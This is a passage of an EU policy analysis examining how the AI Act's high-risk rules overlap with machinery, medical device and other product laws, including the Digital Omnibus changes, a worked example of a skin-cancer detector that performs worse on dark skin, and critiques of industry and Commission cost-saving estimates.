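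Technical standards alone will not fill the gap. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers who follow the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements in Annex III, so they should not have to wait for a second set. As Ståhl and Romani point out, though, a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. There are also few standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reported one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines.

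In August 2026, Ståhl and Romani reported that the Commission had launched a proposal to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. They wrote that nobody yet knew precisely how each safeguard would carry over, and they asked for a timetable with milestones. The act is not yet late, because the Commission still has well over a year to complete it, and its quality will depend on wording that is not yet settled.

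### The equivalence clause for other products

Eleven laws remain in Section A, including those on lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices. For these products, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements if the sectoral law already contains a requirement that protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The limitation must also not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides.

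Suppose a lift uses AI to decide when it is safe to close the doors. Lift law already requires the manufacturer to assess risks. The Commission might conclude that this assessment is as good as the risk management required by Article 9 of the AI Act, and stop applying that article wholly or in part. It could not do the same with Article 10 unless lift law also contained rules on training data that protected passengers equally well. In effect, the Commission has to separate duplicate requirements from complementary ones under the clause. It is harder to say whether medical device law meets this test, and the pending reform of that law could make the answer out of date.

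The clause covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include rules on logs, human oversight, quality management and the duties of importers and suppliers. It leaves out Article 26 on deployers and Articles 72 and 73 on monitoring and incident reports. The Commission therefore cannot use the clause to exempt manufacturers from reporting serious incidents, and those reports could reveal that the Commission had lifted the wrong requirement.

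If the Commission misses its deadline of 2 August 2027, manufacturers still have to comply with both laws in full. Delay under the equivalence clause therefore costs companies money, whereas delay for machinery leaves workers less protected. This is the best reason to prefer the clause as a way of removing overlap. It also gives industry a reason to press the Commission to finish on time, which machinery manufacturers do not obviously have.

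Markeviciute, arguing from the companies' side, objects that such follow-up acts often arrive long after the problems they are meant to fix. A manufacturer designing a lift in 2026 cannot know which requirements will survive and may spend money preparing for duties that the Commission later removes.

The Omnibus does not define "equivalent", which is a weakness for safety. The test is whether the sectoral law lays down sufficient requirements, and the Commission does not have to check how well assessors apply them or whether products have caused harm. The first condition also joins health, safety and fundamental rights with "or", so a sectoral rule might satisfy it by matching the AI Act on safety while ignoring discrimination. The second condition should prevent that. It should also stop small concessions from adding up to a large one, provided that someone keeps track of them.

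A broader exemption covers older designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk product before the duties begin, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. The main exception is AI intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A lift model that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay exempt from the high-risk duties for years, whatever the Commission decides about equivalence.

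### Which AI counts as a safety component

All these duties apply to AI built into a larger product only if the AI is a safety component. The Omnibus kept both parts of that definition, which covers components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure is dangerous, and clarified the first part. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. Under the recitals, the company that provides the AI determines that purpose.

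Three new paragraphs in Article 6 refine this. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b brings back any of these systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, AI no longer counts as high-risk because the product containing it needs outside assessment, if the product needs that assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

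Paragraph 1a seems to exclude, for example, software that plans the routes of warehouse robots to save time, because its purpose is efficiency. But under paragraph 1b the software is still a safety component if a wrong route could send a robot into an aisle full of people. If the robots have separate sensors that always stop them in time, a bad route only wastes electricity and the exclusion stands. Whether anyone has to examine the route planner therefore depends on whether those sensors are good enough.

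Paragraph 1b stops manufacturers from avoiding the rules by relabelling a product. A company that sold its emergency brake as "driver assistance" would still be covered, because a failed brake endangers people. Ståhl and Romani worry that narrowing the definition any further could put AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category. The final wording is stricter than Parliament's March version, which would have excluded assistance and efficiency functions unless their failure "directly" created a risk. The word "directly" might have excluded the route planner, because the robot, not the planner, hits the pedestrian.

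Paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but not property, which the main definition also covers. It is therefore unclear how the two provisions apply to an AI system that optimises an unstaffed furnace and could burn down the building. The manufacturer also first judges whether a failure would be dangerous, and it has a financial reason to answer no. If it does, no notified body will assess the AI under the Act's rules, and any mistake may be discovered only after an accident or an inspection by the authorities.

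The Machinery Regulation has a narrower definition that covers only components a company places on the market independently. But the AI Act's definition determines which AI the new machinery requirements will cover, so a forklift manufacturer that builds its own braking software cannot avoid them just because it does not sell the software separately.

### Simpler designation for notified bodies

The Omnibus lets a testing firm use a single application and a unified assessment to be designated under both a product law and the AI Act, but only if the product law itself provides for a joint procedure. The firm can reuse documents from its existing designation, and a firm designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

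This change removes duplicate work without removing any product requirement. It also keeps a check on each body's competence, because authorities must specify which kinds of AI it may assess. The Omnibus lists codes for these kinds, with separate entries for systems that process images, text or sound, for generative AI, and for emerging types such as AI agents. A body qualified to assess image recognition is therefore not automatically qualified to assess a chatbot in a toy.

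The list has no code for machinery because machinery is no longer in Section A. Bodies that assess AI in forklifts will not need a designation under the AI Act, and their competence will be judged under the Machinery Regulation's general rules for notified bodies. Delegated acts cannot tighten those rules because they can change only Annex III. National authorities could still ask for proof of AI expertise when they designate a body for self-evolving systems, but the AI Act's more specific test will not require them to.

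Several product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a notified body, if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI. For Section A products, the manufacturer must also have followed standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Most of those standards are unfinished, so few companies could use this option today. It will become more attractive as the standards are completed. Their quality will then matter more, because there will be no outside assessor to notice what they leave out.

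The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that show companies how to comply with the AI Act and a product law together. A company could then run one test and write one report for both. If the standards bodies produce these standards, this could remove much of the duplicate work while leaving both laws in place.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's narrower method

The EU had already dealt differently with a similar overlap in cybersecurity rules. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI to be secure. A high-risk AI system that meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts, under that act, as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that requirement. The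 Omnibus repeats this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find.

The cybersecurity rule has two advantages over the machinery exemption. It needs no further act from the Commission, and the manufacturer gets relief from the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement only after showing that the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. If it doesn't, the AI Act's requirement still applies. The relief covers only cybersecurity, so the manufacturer must separately show that the AI is accurate and copes with errors.

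Whether the presumption is safe depends on how closely the two sets of security requirements match. Article 15 mentions attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or altering an image slightly so that the model misreads it. A security assessment that covered only passwords and software updates would miss these. The presumption is sound if assessors under the Cyber Resilience Act also look for attacks on the model. If they do not, it would treat a complementary requirement as a duplicate.

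The presumption also will not help every manufacturer. The maker of a scan reader cannot use it, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices. For machinery, the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement no longer applies directly, and the Commission will have to decide whether to include a similar rule in its delegated acts.

### Aviation as a test of the sectoral route

Civil aviation has been in Section B since the AI Act became law in 2024, so it is an early example of how this route works. Under the Act, the Commission had to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when writing aviation rules about AI safety components.

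The first attempt left this instruction out of seven articles of the main aviation law, including those on air operations and aerodromes. The Omnibus added it to them so that the requirements would be "fully covered". Lawmakers found the omission before it could do any obvious harm, but it shows how easily requirements can be lost when they are applied from one law to another through a chain of cross-references.

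Progress has also been slow. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, 15 months after the AI Act entered into force. It offered technical specifications and guidance for machine-learning systems, but left the work of applying this material to particular areas of aviation for a later stage. In the Omnibus, lawmakers wrote that Section B laws would incorporate the AI Act's requirements "in due course", but set no date for aviation.

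Machinery has stronger legal guarantees than aviation. The Commission must reflect the AI Act's requirements, not just take them into account, the list includes monitoring and incident reporting, and the deadline is August 2028. Aviation may still be the easier case in practice, because EASA's specialists write detailed rules and certify aircraft designs themselves, and a new aircraft cannot carry passengers until it is approved. Machinery has no comparable agency, and manufacturers choose and pay the notified bodies that assess their products. If aviation needed more than a year to produce a first proposal, the machinery deadline is tighter than it seems.

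### Liability if the rules fall short

If the delegated acts are late or weak, an injured worker may still be able to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to test their AI even where no safety law specifies how.

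Ahmadi and Haas (2026), who advise companies on the change, write that until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers of machines with AI must still carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards. They add that manufacturers should take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

But liability works less well where safety rules are missing. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If machinery law has no requirement on training data, the driver in Ståhl and Romani's example cannot cite a breach of one when the forklift fails to recognise a colleague. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases, but they cannot order it to produce logs the machine never kept.

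## Legal texts: do medical device law and the AI Act require the same things?

Medical devices did not get the exemption that machinery got, so from 2 August 2028 a manufacturer of medical AI must satisfy both the MDR and the AI Act. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI Act requirements it can limit because device law already protects patients equally well. Parliament and the Council are also considering the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, which would exempt devices from most of the AI Act whether or not the two laws require the same things.

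### Ten requirements side by side

The table compares the AI Act's main duties for manufacturers with the MDR. An AI Act requirement counts as a duplicate if a manufacturer that complies with the MDR has already produced almost all the evidence it requires. It counts as partly covered if the MDR deals with the same hazard but requires less evidence or a different kind. It counts as missing if a manufacturer could comply with the MDR without doing it at all.

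| AI Act requirement | What the MDR already requires | What the AI Act adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A continuous process for risks to patients and users, including foreseeable misuse | Risks to fundamental rights | Duplicate for health and safety |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | Clinical evidence on the device's target patients | Rules on training and test data, and a search for bias and gaps | Partly covered |
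| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A full technical file | Details of the model and its data, in the same file | Duplicate |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 19) | No equivalent | Records of events while the system runs, kept for at least six months | Missing |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Instructions on purpose, target patients, performance and remaining risks | Accuracy for specific groups where appropriate, and help with interpreting the output | Partly covered |
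| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design that reduces mistakes by users | Ways to override or stop the system, and to guard against relying on it too much | Partly covered |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reliable, repeatable performance and information security | Protection against corrupted training data and manipulated inputs | Partly covered |
| Quality management (Article 17) | A full quality management system | Procedures for managing data | Duplicate |
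| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | A plan for collecting performance and safety data throughout the device's life | Little, apart from interaction with other AI systems | Duplicate |
| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | Reports of incidents that harm health | Reports of breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Missing, for rights only |

As the laws are written, the four duplicated requirements already add little work. The AI Act lets manufacturers meet three of them through the systems they run for the MDR, and Article 11 calls for a single technical file covering both laws. Taking devices out of the Act would therefore save little work on those four, and most of what manufacturers would stop doing is in the other six rows.

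Merging two systems still takes effort because the laws use different vocabulary and set different thresholds for when a modified product needs a new assessment. Someone has to check line by line that one set of procedures satisfies both laws. Good guidelines could save companies across the industry from each repeating much of that work.

Lawmakers avoided one overlap when they first wrote the AI Act. Device manufacturers report injuries only under the MDR, because Article 73 limits their AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. If AI software that reads scans misses a tumour, the manufacturer files one report. This approach works well because it removes the duplicate report but keeps the duty to report rights breaches, which complements the MDR.

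The "partly covered" rows are the hardest to judge. On human oversight, for example, the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk that users make mistakes, perhaps by making a display hard to misread. But a tired radiologist can read the display correctly and still accept a wrong answer. The AI Act calls this danger automation bias and requires a design that helps users stay aware of it.

The MDR may cover more than the table suggests. Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art. If good practice in machine learning now includes testing for bias, the MDR arguably requires such tests without mentioning them. That reading is plausible, but it leaves each assessor to decide what good practice includes. When the European Commission evaluated the current law, it found that national authorities and notified bodies did not apply the requirements consistently.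 A manufacturer can choose among the 51 notified bodies under the MDR.

The 2025 guidance from the MDCG and the AI Board also treats the AI Act as a complement to device law. It is not binding, but the Commission chairs the MDCG. The Commission's proposal to take devices out of the AI Act is hard to reconcile with that guidance, unless device law takes over the AI-specific requirements.

### A tool that misses cancer in some patients

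Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of moles and flags possible skin cancer. The software was trained mostly on pictures of light skin and is worse at recognising cancer on dark skin. About 5% of the cancer patients it is meant to help have dark skin.

The company runs a clinical study of 200 people with skin cancer, including ten with dark skin. The software finds the cancer in 180 of the 190 light-skinned patients and six of the ten dark-skinned ones. Its overall detection rate is 93%, which looks good.

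The problem is hard to see because the study is representative of the target patients. It includes only ten dark-skinned patients, so the true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Measuring it to within ten percentage points would take about 90 dark-skinned patients. A study that kept the same proportions would then need 1,800 patients in total, so the company would do better to recruit extra dark-skinned patients.

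Under the MDR, a notified body could ask for those extra patients, but a less careful one could accept the 93%. Article 10 of the AI Act would make the problem harder to miss, because the company would have to examine its training data for gaps and for biases likely to affect people's health. Counting the training photographs by skin tone would probably reveal the shortage before the clinical study began, and at much lower cost. Article 13 would require the instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the software works for specific groups. A dermatologist who read the figure for dark-skinned patients would know to be careful when using the software on them.

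None of this guarantees that the company would fix the software. The AI Act sets no minimum detection rate for any group, and the words "where appropriate" leave room for argument. The company could also restrict the software's intended purpose to light-skinned patients. That would be honest, but some doctors might use the software on other patients anyway.

Under either law, the failure would be hard to catch through monitoring after sale. In the study, the results for dark-skinned patients lower the overall detection rate by less than two percentage points, a drop that ordinary differences between clinics could easily hide. The logs required by the AI Act would not show the pattern unless somebody linked them to patient records that include skin tone.

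Some versions of this tool, such as software that a hospital writes for its own patients, would escape the AI Act's high-risk duties even if devices stayed in Section A. Under the European Commission's proposal, the hospital could pass the software to another hospital if this served patients or public health. The second hospital might have many more dark-skinned patients than the first. It would have to report incidents to the first hospital, but no notified body would have checked the tool for either hospital's patients.

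### What the Commission proposed for medical AI

COM(2025) 1023 would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The preamble says that applying the laws in parallel "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation", but does not identify any overlapping requirement. *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the change a "disruptive shift" that would exempt medical AI from most of the Act.

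In return, the Commission would gain the power to add requirements to Annex I of the MDR, which lists the general safety and performance requirements for devices. When it writes rules for high-risk AI in devices, it would have to take into account Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include the rules on data, logs and human oversight.

This promise is weaker than the one for machinery, where the Commission must act by August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's requirements. For devices, the Commission "may" use its powers "where needed" under the preamble, and the new provision sets no deadline and does not mention the AI Act's articles on quality management, monitoring or incident reports. That omission matters less for devices than it would for machines, because the MDR already has strong rules on all three.

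The proposed timetable could leave the Commission little time to set AI requirements for devices. Devices would leave Section A on the day the reform enters into force, but the Commission's new power would begin six months later. If the reform entered into force on 1 July 2027, roughly when the Commission expected, the power would start on 1 January 2028. Parliament and the Council can take up to six months to object to a delegated act under the MDR. To be sure of having AI requirements in place by 2 August 2028, the Commission would therefore have to adopt them by about the start of February, a month after gaining the power.

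The Commission could draft the act in advance, and it can already issue common specifications and clarify how existing requirements apply. But those tools cannot create a new duty to keep logs. If the Commission did nothing, patients would lack that protection from August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties would otherwise begin.

The proposal is stronger on the competence of assessors. According to its preamble, notified bodies that assess high-risk AI in devices should still meet the AI-related requirements in Article 31 of the AI Act. Assessors for machinery do not have to meet these requirements. It is somewhat odd to insist on AI expertise while removing the AI requirements that the experts would check, though expert assessors might still ask better questions under the MDR's general rules.

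The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that there were "no viable alternatives" to its targeted measures. A month earlier, it had itself proposed an alternative for AI in the Digital Omnibus, which would have kept devices in Section A and made it easier for notified bodies to apply both laws. The Commission based the device reform partly on an evaluation of the MDR and IVDR, but that evaluation could not measure the cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk duties because no manufacturer was subject to them yet.

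The Commission also invited comments in September and October 2025. Companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 responses, and one came from a consumer organisation. Respondents supported making device law more consistent with other EU laws, including those on AI. The two laws can be made consistent while both still apply, so supporting consistency is not quite the same as supporting an exemption.

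### Changes to the checks that would remain

Moving devices to Section B would leave the MDR to do nearly all the work of protecting patients from faulty AI. The same reform would loosen several of the MDR's own checks:

- Certificates, which now last up to five years, would normally have no expiry date. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead.
- Where there are no safety issues, routine audits of a company would take place every two years. Unannounced audits would require a specific cause.
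- After certifying a medium-risk product, assessors would examine further technical files only if monitoring data raised concerns.
- Companies could rely on a wider range of clinical data, and more easily on data from an equivalent device.

These changes may be sensible for a surgical clamp that has not changed in 20 years, but they suit AI less well. Two programs with the same purpose can learn from different images and fail on different patients, so clinical data from one may reveal little about the other. Waiting for monitoring data to raise concerns also works only if the data can show the problem, and for the mole software they probably would not.

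The reform would also put some software in a lower risk class. In *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026), Al-Faruque reported that experts at an industry conference thought the proposal would clarify how software is classified. Classification also determines whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. A program that moved from class IIa to class I would usually need no outside assessment, so its AI would no longer be high-risk, even if lawmakers kept devices in Section A, where both laws apply.

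Other parts of the reform would strengthen oversight. Teams including experts from the Commission and other member states would help monitor notified bodies at least every two years. The MDR's general requirements would mention cybersecurity explicitly, which would narrow one of the gaps in the table. Where appropriate, a manufacturer and its notified body would agree in advance on a plan for changes the manufacturer may make to a product. Under such a plan, the maker of the mole software could retrain it on more pictures of dark skin without waiting for a new approval each time. The plan would be safest if it also required the company to check that retraining had not made the software worse for anyone else.

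The Commission plans to evaluate the amended law after five years, with "no increase in serious incidents" as one measure of success. That would be a poor test for diagnostic AI, because a missed cancer often looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, so nobody reports it. Detection rates for different patient groups would be more informative, but companies would be less likely to produce them without the AI Act's requirements.

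### Arguments over the move

MedTech Europe denies that moving devices to Section B would reduce oversight. It gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires the developer to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage safety throughout its life. This is true, but these duties correspond mainly to the duplicate rows of the table, and the example does not address logs or the quality of training data. The association's objection to a "separate conformity pathway" is also weaker than it sounds, because one notified body would apply both laws in the same procedure.

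Critics of the move sometimes overstate their case too. In March 2026, Health Action International argued that patients need AI safeguards immediately because hospitals already use these systems, but keeping devices in Section A does not provide safeguards until August 2028, when the duties start. Its better argument is that Section A sets a fixed date for the safeguards, whereas Section B leaves both their timing and content to later decisions.

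The organisation is more persuasive about hospitals. The MDR deals mostly with manufacturers, while the AI Act also places duties on hospitals that use AI. Health Action International cites a warning from the Standing Committee of European Doctors that, without duties on hospitals and support for AI training, doctors may not know when to question a system. The Commission could not easily use its proposed power over Annex I of the MDR to restore these duties, because that annex sets requirements for devices, not hospitals. Supporters of the move could reply that national health law and professional standards already govern how hospitals use equipment, but those rules vary between countries and many predate medical AI.

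Both sides claim to offer companies more certainty. For MedTech Europe, certainty means a single legal framework. Palmieri and Nolte, in the Petrie-Flom Center's article, argue that developers would lose stable expectations and might have to redesign products if the Commission later restored requirements at short notice. They add that companies that had already invested in reducing bias could have to compete with products built to do the legal minimum. But Section A is not very predictable now either, because manufacturers do not yet know which requirements the Commission will limit under the equivalence clause, and most of the technical standards are unfinished.

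Testing organisations object to the move for another reason. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, TÜV-Verband asks whether lawmakers mean to require AI tests while deleting AI rules. The association fears that devices will leave the AI Act almost unnoticed as part of a larger reform. The Commission can reply that notified bodies would still need AI expertise and would still assess most medical AI, but this doesn't address what they would test for.

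The Commission says the move would prevent overlapping requirements, simplify the rules and avoid stifling innovation. Hogan Lovells expects that complying with both laws would delay market access. If so, the move could also improve safety, because some patients would miss an early diagnosis if a good cancer detector reached hospitals a year late. It is uncertain how much time the move would save, because the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet delayed any device.

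Much of this dispute is about the order of the changes. Lawmakers could move devices out of Section A only after the Commission had added equivalent requirements to the MDR. MedTech Europe would eventually get its single framework and, as with the equivalence clause, any delay would cost companies money instead of leaving patients less protected. The duties on hospitals would still need a separate solution.

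### From the May deal to the December vote

The Commission's digital department wrote the Omnibus of November 2025, which kept medical AI within the AI Act's high-risk rules. A month later, the Commission's health department proposed taking medical AI out of those rules. Parliament and the Council were therefore discussing conflicting plans for the same products at the same time.

Parliament preferred the second approach. On 26 March 2026 it voted by a large majority to move devices to Section B as part of the Omnibus, Medical Device Network reported. The publication also quoted a commentator, Gilbert, who welcomed the idea of putting the AI requirements into device law, with the "major caveat" that it was unclear when, or whether, this would happen.

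On 28 April, negotiators from Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal, according to MedTech Europe (2026). They reached one in early May that left devices under both laws. The Council had wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly, with device law shaping how manufacturers demonstrate compliance. Industry did get a later start date, a narrower definition of a safety component and the equivalence clause. The pending device reform probably made the compromise easier for Parliament to accept, because the reform could still change the arrangement. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected that reform to become the main forum for settling the overlap.

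Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS reported that it largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned about exemptions from the AI Act. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the committee did not reject the move to Section B. The committee's version would be considerably safer than the original if it included a deadline for the Commission to add AI requirements, or a duty to "reflect" the AI Act instead of taking it into account.

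The full Parliament is due to vote later in December and can still change the text before negotiating with the Council. In the spring, the Council insisted on keeping devices under both laws, so it may resist again. But nine governments, including France's and Germany's, called for reforms to device law in 2024, and some may accept the AI exemption to get the rest of the package. The Commission originally expected the reform to become law in the second quarter of 2027. If the negotiators have not finished by 2 August 2028, devices will come under the AI Act's high-risk duties as planned, except any duties the Commission has limited under the equivalence clause.

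## Cost estimates and surveys: what overlapping rules cost manufacturers

Supporters of moving products out of the AI Act expect large savings for companies. Dropping any requirement saves money, but it also removes a protection unless the requirement duplicates another. The useful figure is therefore the cost of duplicate requirements, which is usually much harder to find than the total cost of complying with the Act.

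### The Standard Cost Model

Most official estimates of paperwork costs use the Standard Cost Model, which the Dutch government developed in the early 2000s and other governments later used to set targets for cutting red tape. It multiplies the hours a task takes by the hourly cost of the person doing it, the number of times a firm does it each year, and the number of firms.

Suppose a rule requires manufacturers of forklifts with AI to write a safety report twice a year. Each report takes an engineer 40 hours at €50 an hour, and the rule covers 300 firms:

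40 hours × €50 × 2 reports × 300 firms = €1.2 million a year

Abolishing the rule would probably save less than that. If a careful manufacturer would spend 30 of the 40 hours on the same analysis anyway, abolishing the rule would save only the other ten, or €300,000 across the industry. If machinery law already required a report with the same contents, the engineer might need five hours to reformat it. The duplicate cost would then be €150,000, an eighth of the headline figure.

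The model also omits benefits. If the reports prevent one €2 million accident a year, abolishing them loses money. The formula leaves out delay too, although a company that waits six months for a certificate loses six months of sales even if nobody there does any extra work.

Some of the largest costs may never show up as hours. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, describes a manufacturer whose production line kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, looked at what the AI Act would require, and abandoned the project. The loss was real, but it isn't clear that duplication caused it. The company's list of requirements included evidence about bias, which machinery law does not require and which matters for a camera that has to recognise every worker. It also included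 a data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection law would require even without the AI Act.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

The best-known figure for machinery comes from DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies and national trade bodies. In *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from 7 May, the day of the Omnibus deal, the association said the machinery exemption would spare a typical small or medium-sized company (SME) "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs".

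Two months earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter to lawmakers from dozens of trade associations, had given the same amount, €600,000, as the whole initial cost of complying with the AI Act, including certification and staff. The word "duplicative" was added in May, without a new study to support it.

Both documents cite the same research on technical standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI. The organisations ranged in size from five people to about 4,000 and worked in fields including medicine, finance, defence and publishing. The interviews were meant to show how companies were preparing for standards that were mostly unfinished, and the costs they reported were largely ones they expected to pay.

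Bonefeld-Dahl's article shows how three of those costs add up to €600,000:

- €100,000 a year for compliance staff, which the study attributes to AI providers in general.
- €200,000 for certification, based on one medical technology company that expected to pay more than that.
- €300,000 a year in operating costs, the top of a range reported by legal technology companies.

No single company in the study reported all three amounts, and none of the amounts is attributed to a machinery manufacturer. The legal technology companies may well have included staff in their annual costs, in which case the sum counts some salaries twice. Their software also isn't covered by a product safety law such as the Machinery Regulation, so their AI Act work didn't duplicate work under a sectoral rule. The certification estimate came from the medical sector, which did not get the exemption.

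The March letter breaks the figure down differently. It lists staff and certification costs that add up to a little over €300,000, plus 10–20% of managers' time. To reach the total, that time would have to be worth nearly €300,000. That is hard to believe for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees, the kind of company for which Kilian and colleagues called the burden significant.

The researchers have interests in the subject, but these do not all favor the same conclusion. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would bear the costs, and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck works at the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm. Their interviews are useful evidence that small companies expect the Act to be expensive, but they were not designed to measure what a typical manufacturer would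 pay or how much of that would come from duplicated requirements.

Even if €600,000 were the right total for a forklift company, the exemption would not necessarily save the company that much. A company whose AI counts as "self-evolving" needs a notified body under machinery law anyway, and the European Commission still has to add AI requirements to that law. Suppose €150,000 of the total pays for duplicate work and €450,000 pays for complementary work, such as checking training data and keeping logs. If the Commission restores the complementary requirements in full, the company saves €150,000. Any larger saving would come from doing less to make the forklift safe.

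### What the Commission counted in the AI omnibus

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* SWD(2025) 836 estimates that the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297.2–433.2 million a year. The Commission had an interest in showing that the changes were worthwhile, since it was asking Parliament and the Council to adopt them. But it published its assumptions, so readers can examine how it calculated the total.

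| Proposed change | Annual saving | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms no longer have to ensure their staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 firms that use AI, at €1,000 each |
| High-risk duties wait until standards are ready | €68–204 million | A 34% rise in costs if standards are missing |
| The EU's AI Office supervises more systems centrally | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials, at €60,000 each |
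| Simpler documents for firms slightly too large to be SMEs | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms, at €2,000 each |
| No registration for systems exempted from the high-risk rules | €148,500 | 1,485 firms, at 2.5 hours and €40 an hour |

None of these lines measures the overlap between the AI Act and product law. The Commission proposed changes that would reduce that overlap, such as a single application for notified bodies, but wrote that it had no reliable evidence to calculate how much the changes would save.

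Staff training accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total. Many firms train their staff without being required to, so the Commission tried to count only the extra cost. Its figure of €1,000 per firm is a guess. In its survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the AI Act early, 36% put their additional cost between €0 and €10,000 a year. The Commission chose a low figure in that range because large companies were overrepresented in the survey. If the true average were €500, the training estimate, which is the largest in the table, would halve.

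This line has also caused confusion about product rules. Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to simpler requirements for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation. In the Commission's table, simpler documentation saves €2.5 million. The €225 million figure probably also includes the €222.75 million for staff training, since the two add up to €225.25 million.

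The estimated saving from waiting for standards, up to €204 million, depends on the same survey of 44 respondents. The Commission asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, and 40% of those who answered the question could not say. Its average of 34% matches what you get by taking the middle of each answer band, using 80% for the top band, and counting those who could not say as zero. Leaving out those who could not say would raise the average to about 57%. The published percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so at most 18 gave an estimate.

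The Commission's estimate and its reassurance about safety also predate the machinery exemption. The Commission expected no effect on safety because its proposal did not change which systems were covered or what requirements they had to meet.

*The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the think tank Jacques Delors Centre, calls the savings estimates for the wider digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. This criticism is fair for the AI figures, which include what companies would save but not the value of what anyone might lose.

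### The €3 billion device reform

The savings claimed for the device reform are much larger. In its summary of the proposal, the European Parliament puts them at €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. Readers could easily assume that much of this comes from taking medical AI out of the AI Act.

Changing how the AI Act applies to medical devices probably accounts for little or none of the estimated savings. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) lists 19 detailed calculations, on subjects such as clinical evidence, audits, certificate renewals and fee reductions. None is labelled as covering the AI Act. Almost any device manufacturer could benefit from the changes behind these calculations, whether or not its products contain AI, and lawmakers could adopt them while leaving devices in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I.

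The same document does give examples of duplication, but within device law. Manufacturers have to write several plans and reports on how a product performs after sale, often repeating the same information. National authorities and notified bodies also assess the same serious incidents in parallel. Merging the reports would remove duplicate work. The parallel assessments are less clearly duplicates, because a second assessor might notice what the first one missed.

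In *The EU Commission says this will save €2.1 billion*, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, disputes the part of the total that the Commission expects to save through changes to conformity assessment. All notified bodies together earned about €475 million in 2024, so Team-NB argues that these changes cannot save companies €2.1 billion, more than four times that amount.

The argument does not quite work, because manufacturers also pay their own staff to prepare for assessments. Team-NB itself says that fees make up less than 10% of the cost of complying with device law. That would put the total above €4.75 billion, so a saving of €2.1 billion is arithmetically possible. But it could mean cutting the industry's compliance costs by as much as 44%, which seems a lot to expect from fewer audits and file reviews.

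Team-NB's better objection is that the Commission counted safety work that manufacturers would have to do even without a notified body. This is the same mistake as counting all 40 hours of the forklift report. Team-NB's members would lose income if manufacturers needed fewer assessments, so there is reason to check its figures, but that does not make the objection wrong.

### Devices that leave the market

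Heavy rules can harm patients. If renewing a certificate costs more than a rarely used device earns, the manufacturer may stop selling it, and a surgeon may have to operate with something less suitable. Some patients could then receive worse care even if the devices still on sale are safer on average.

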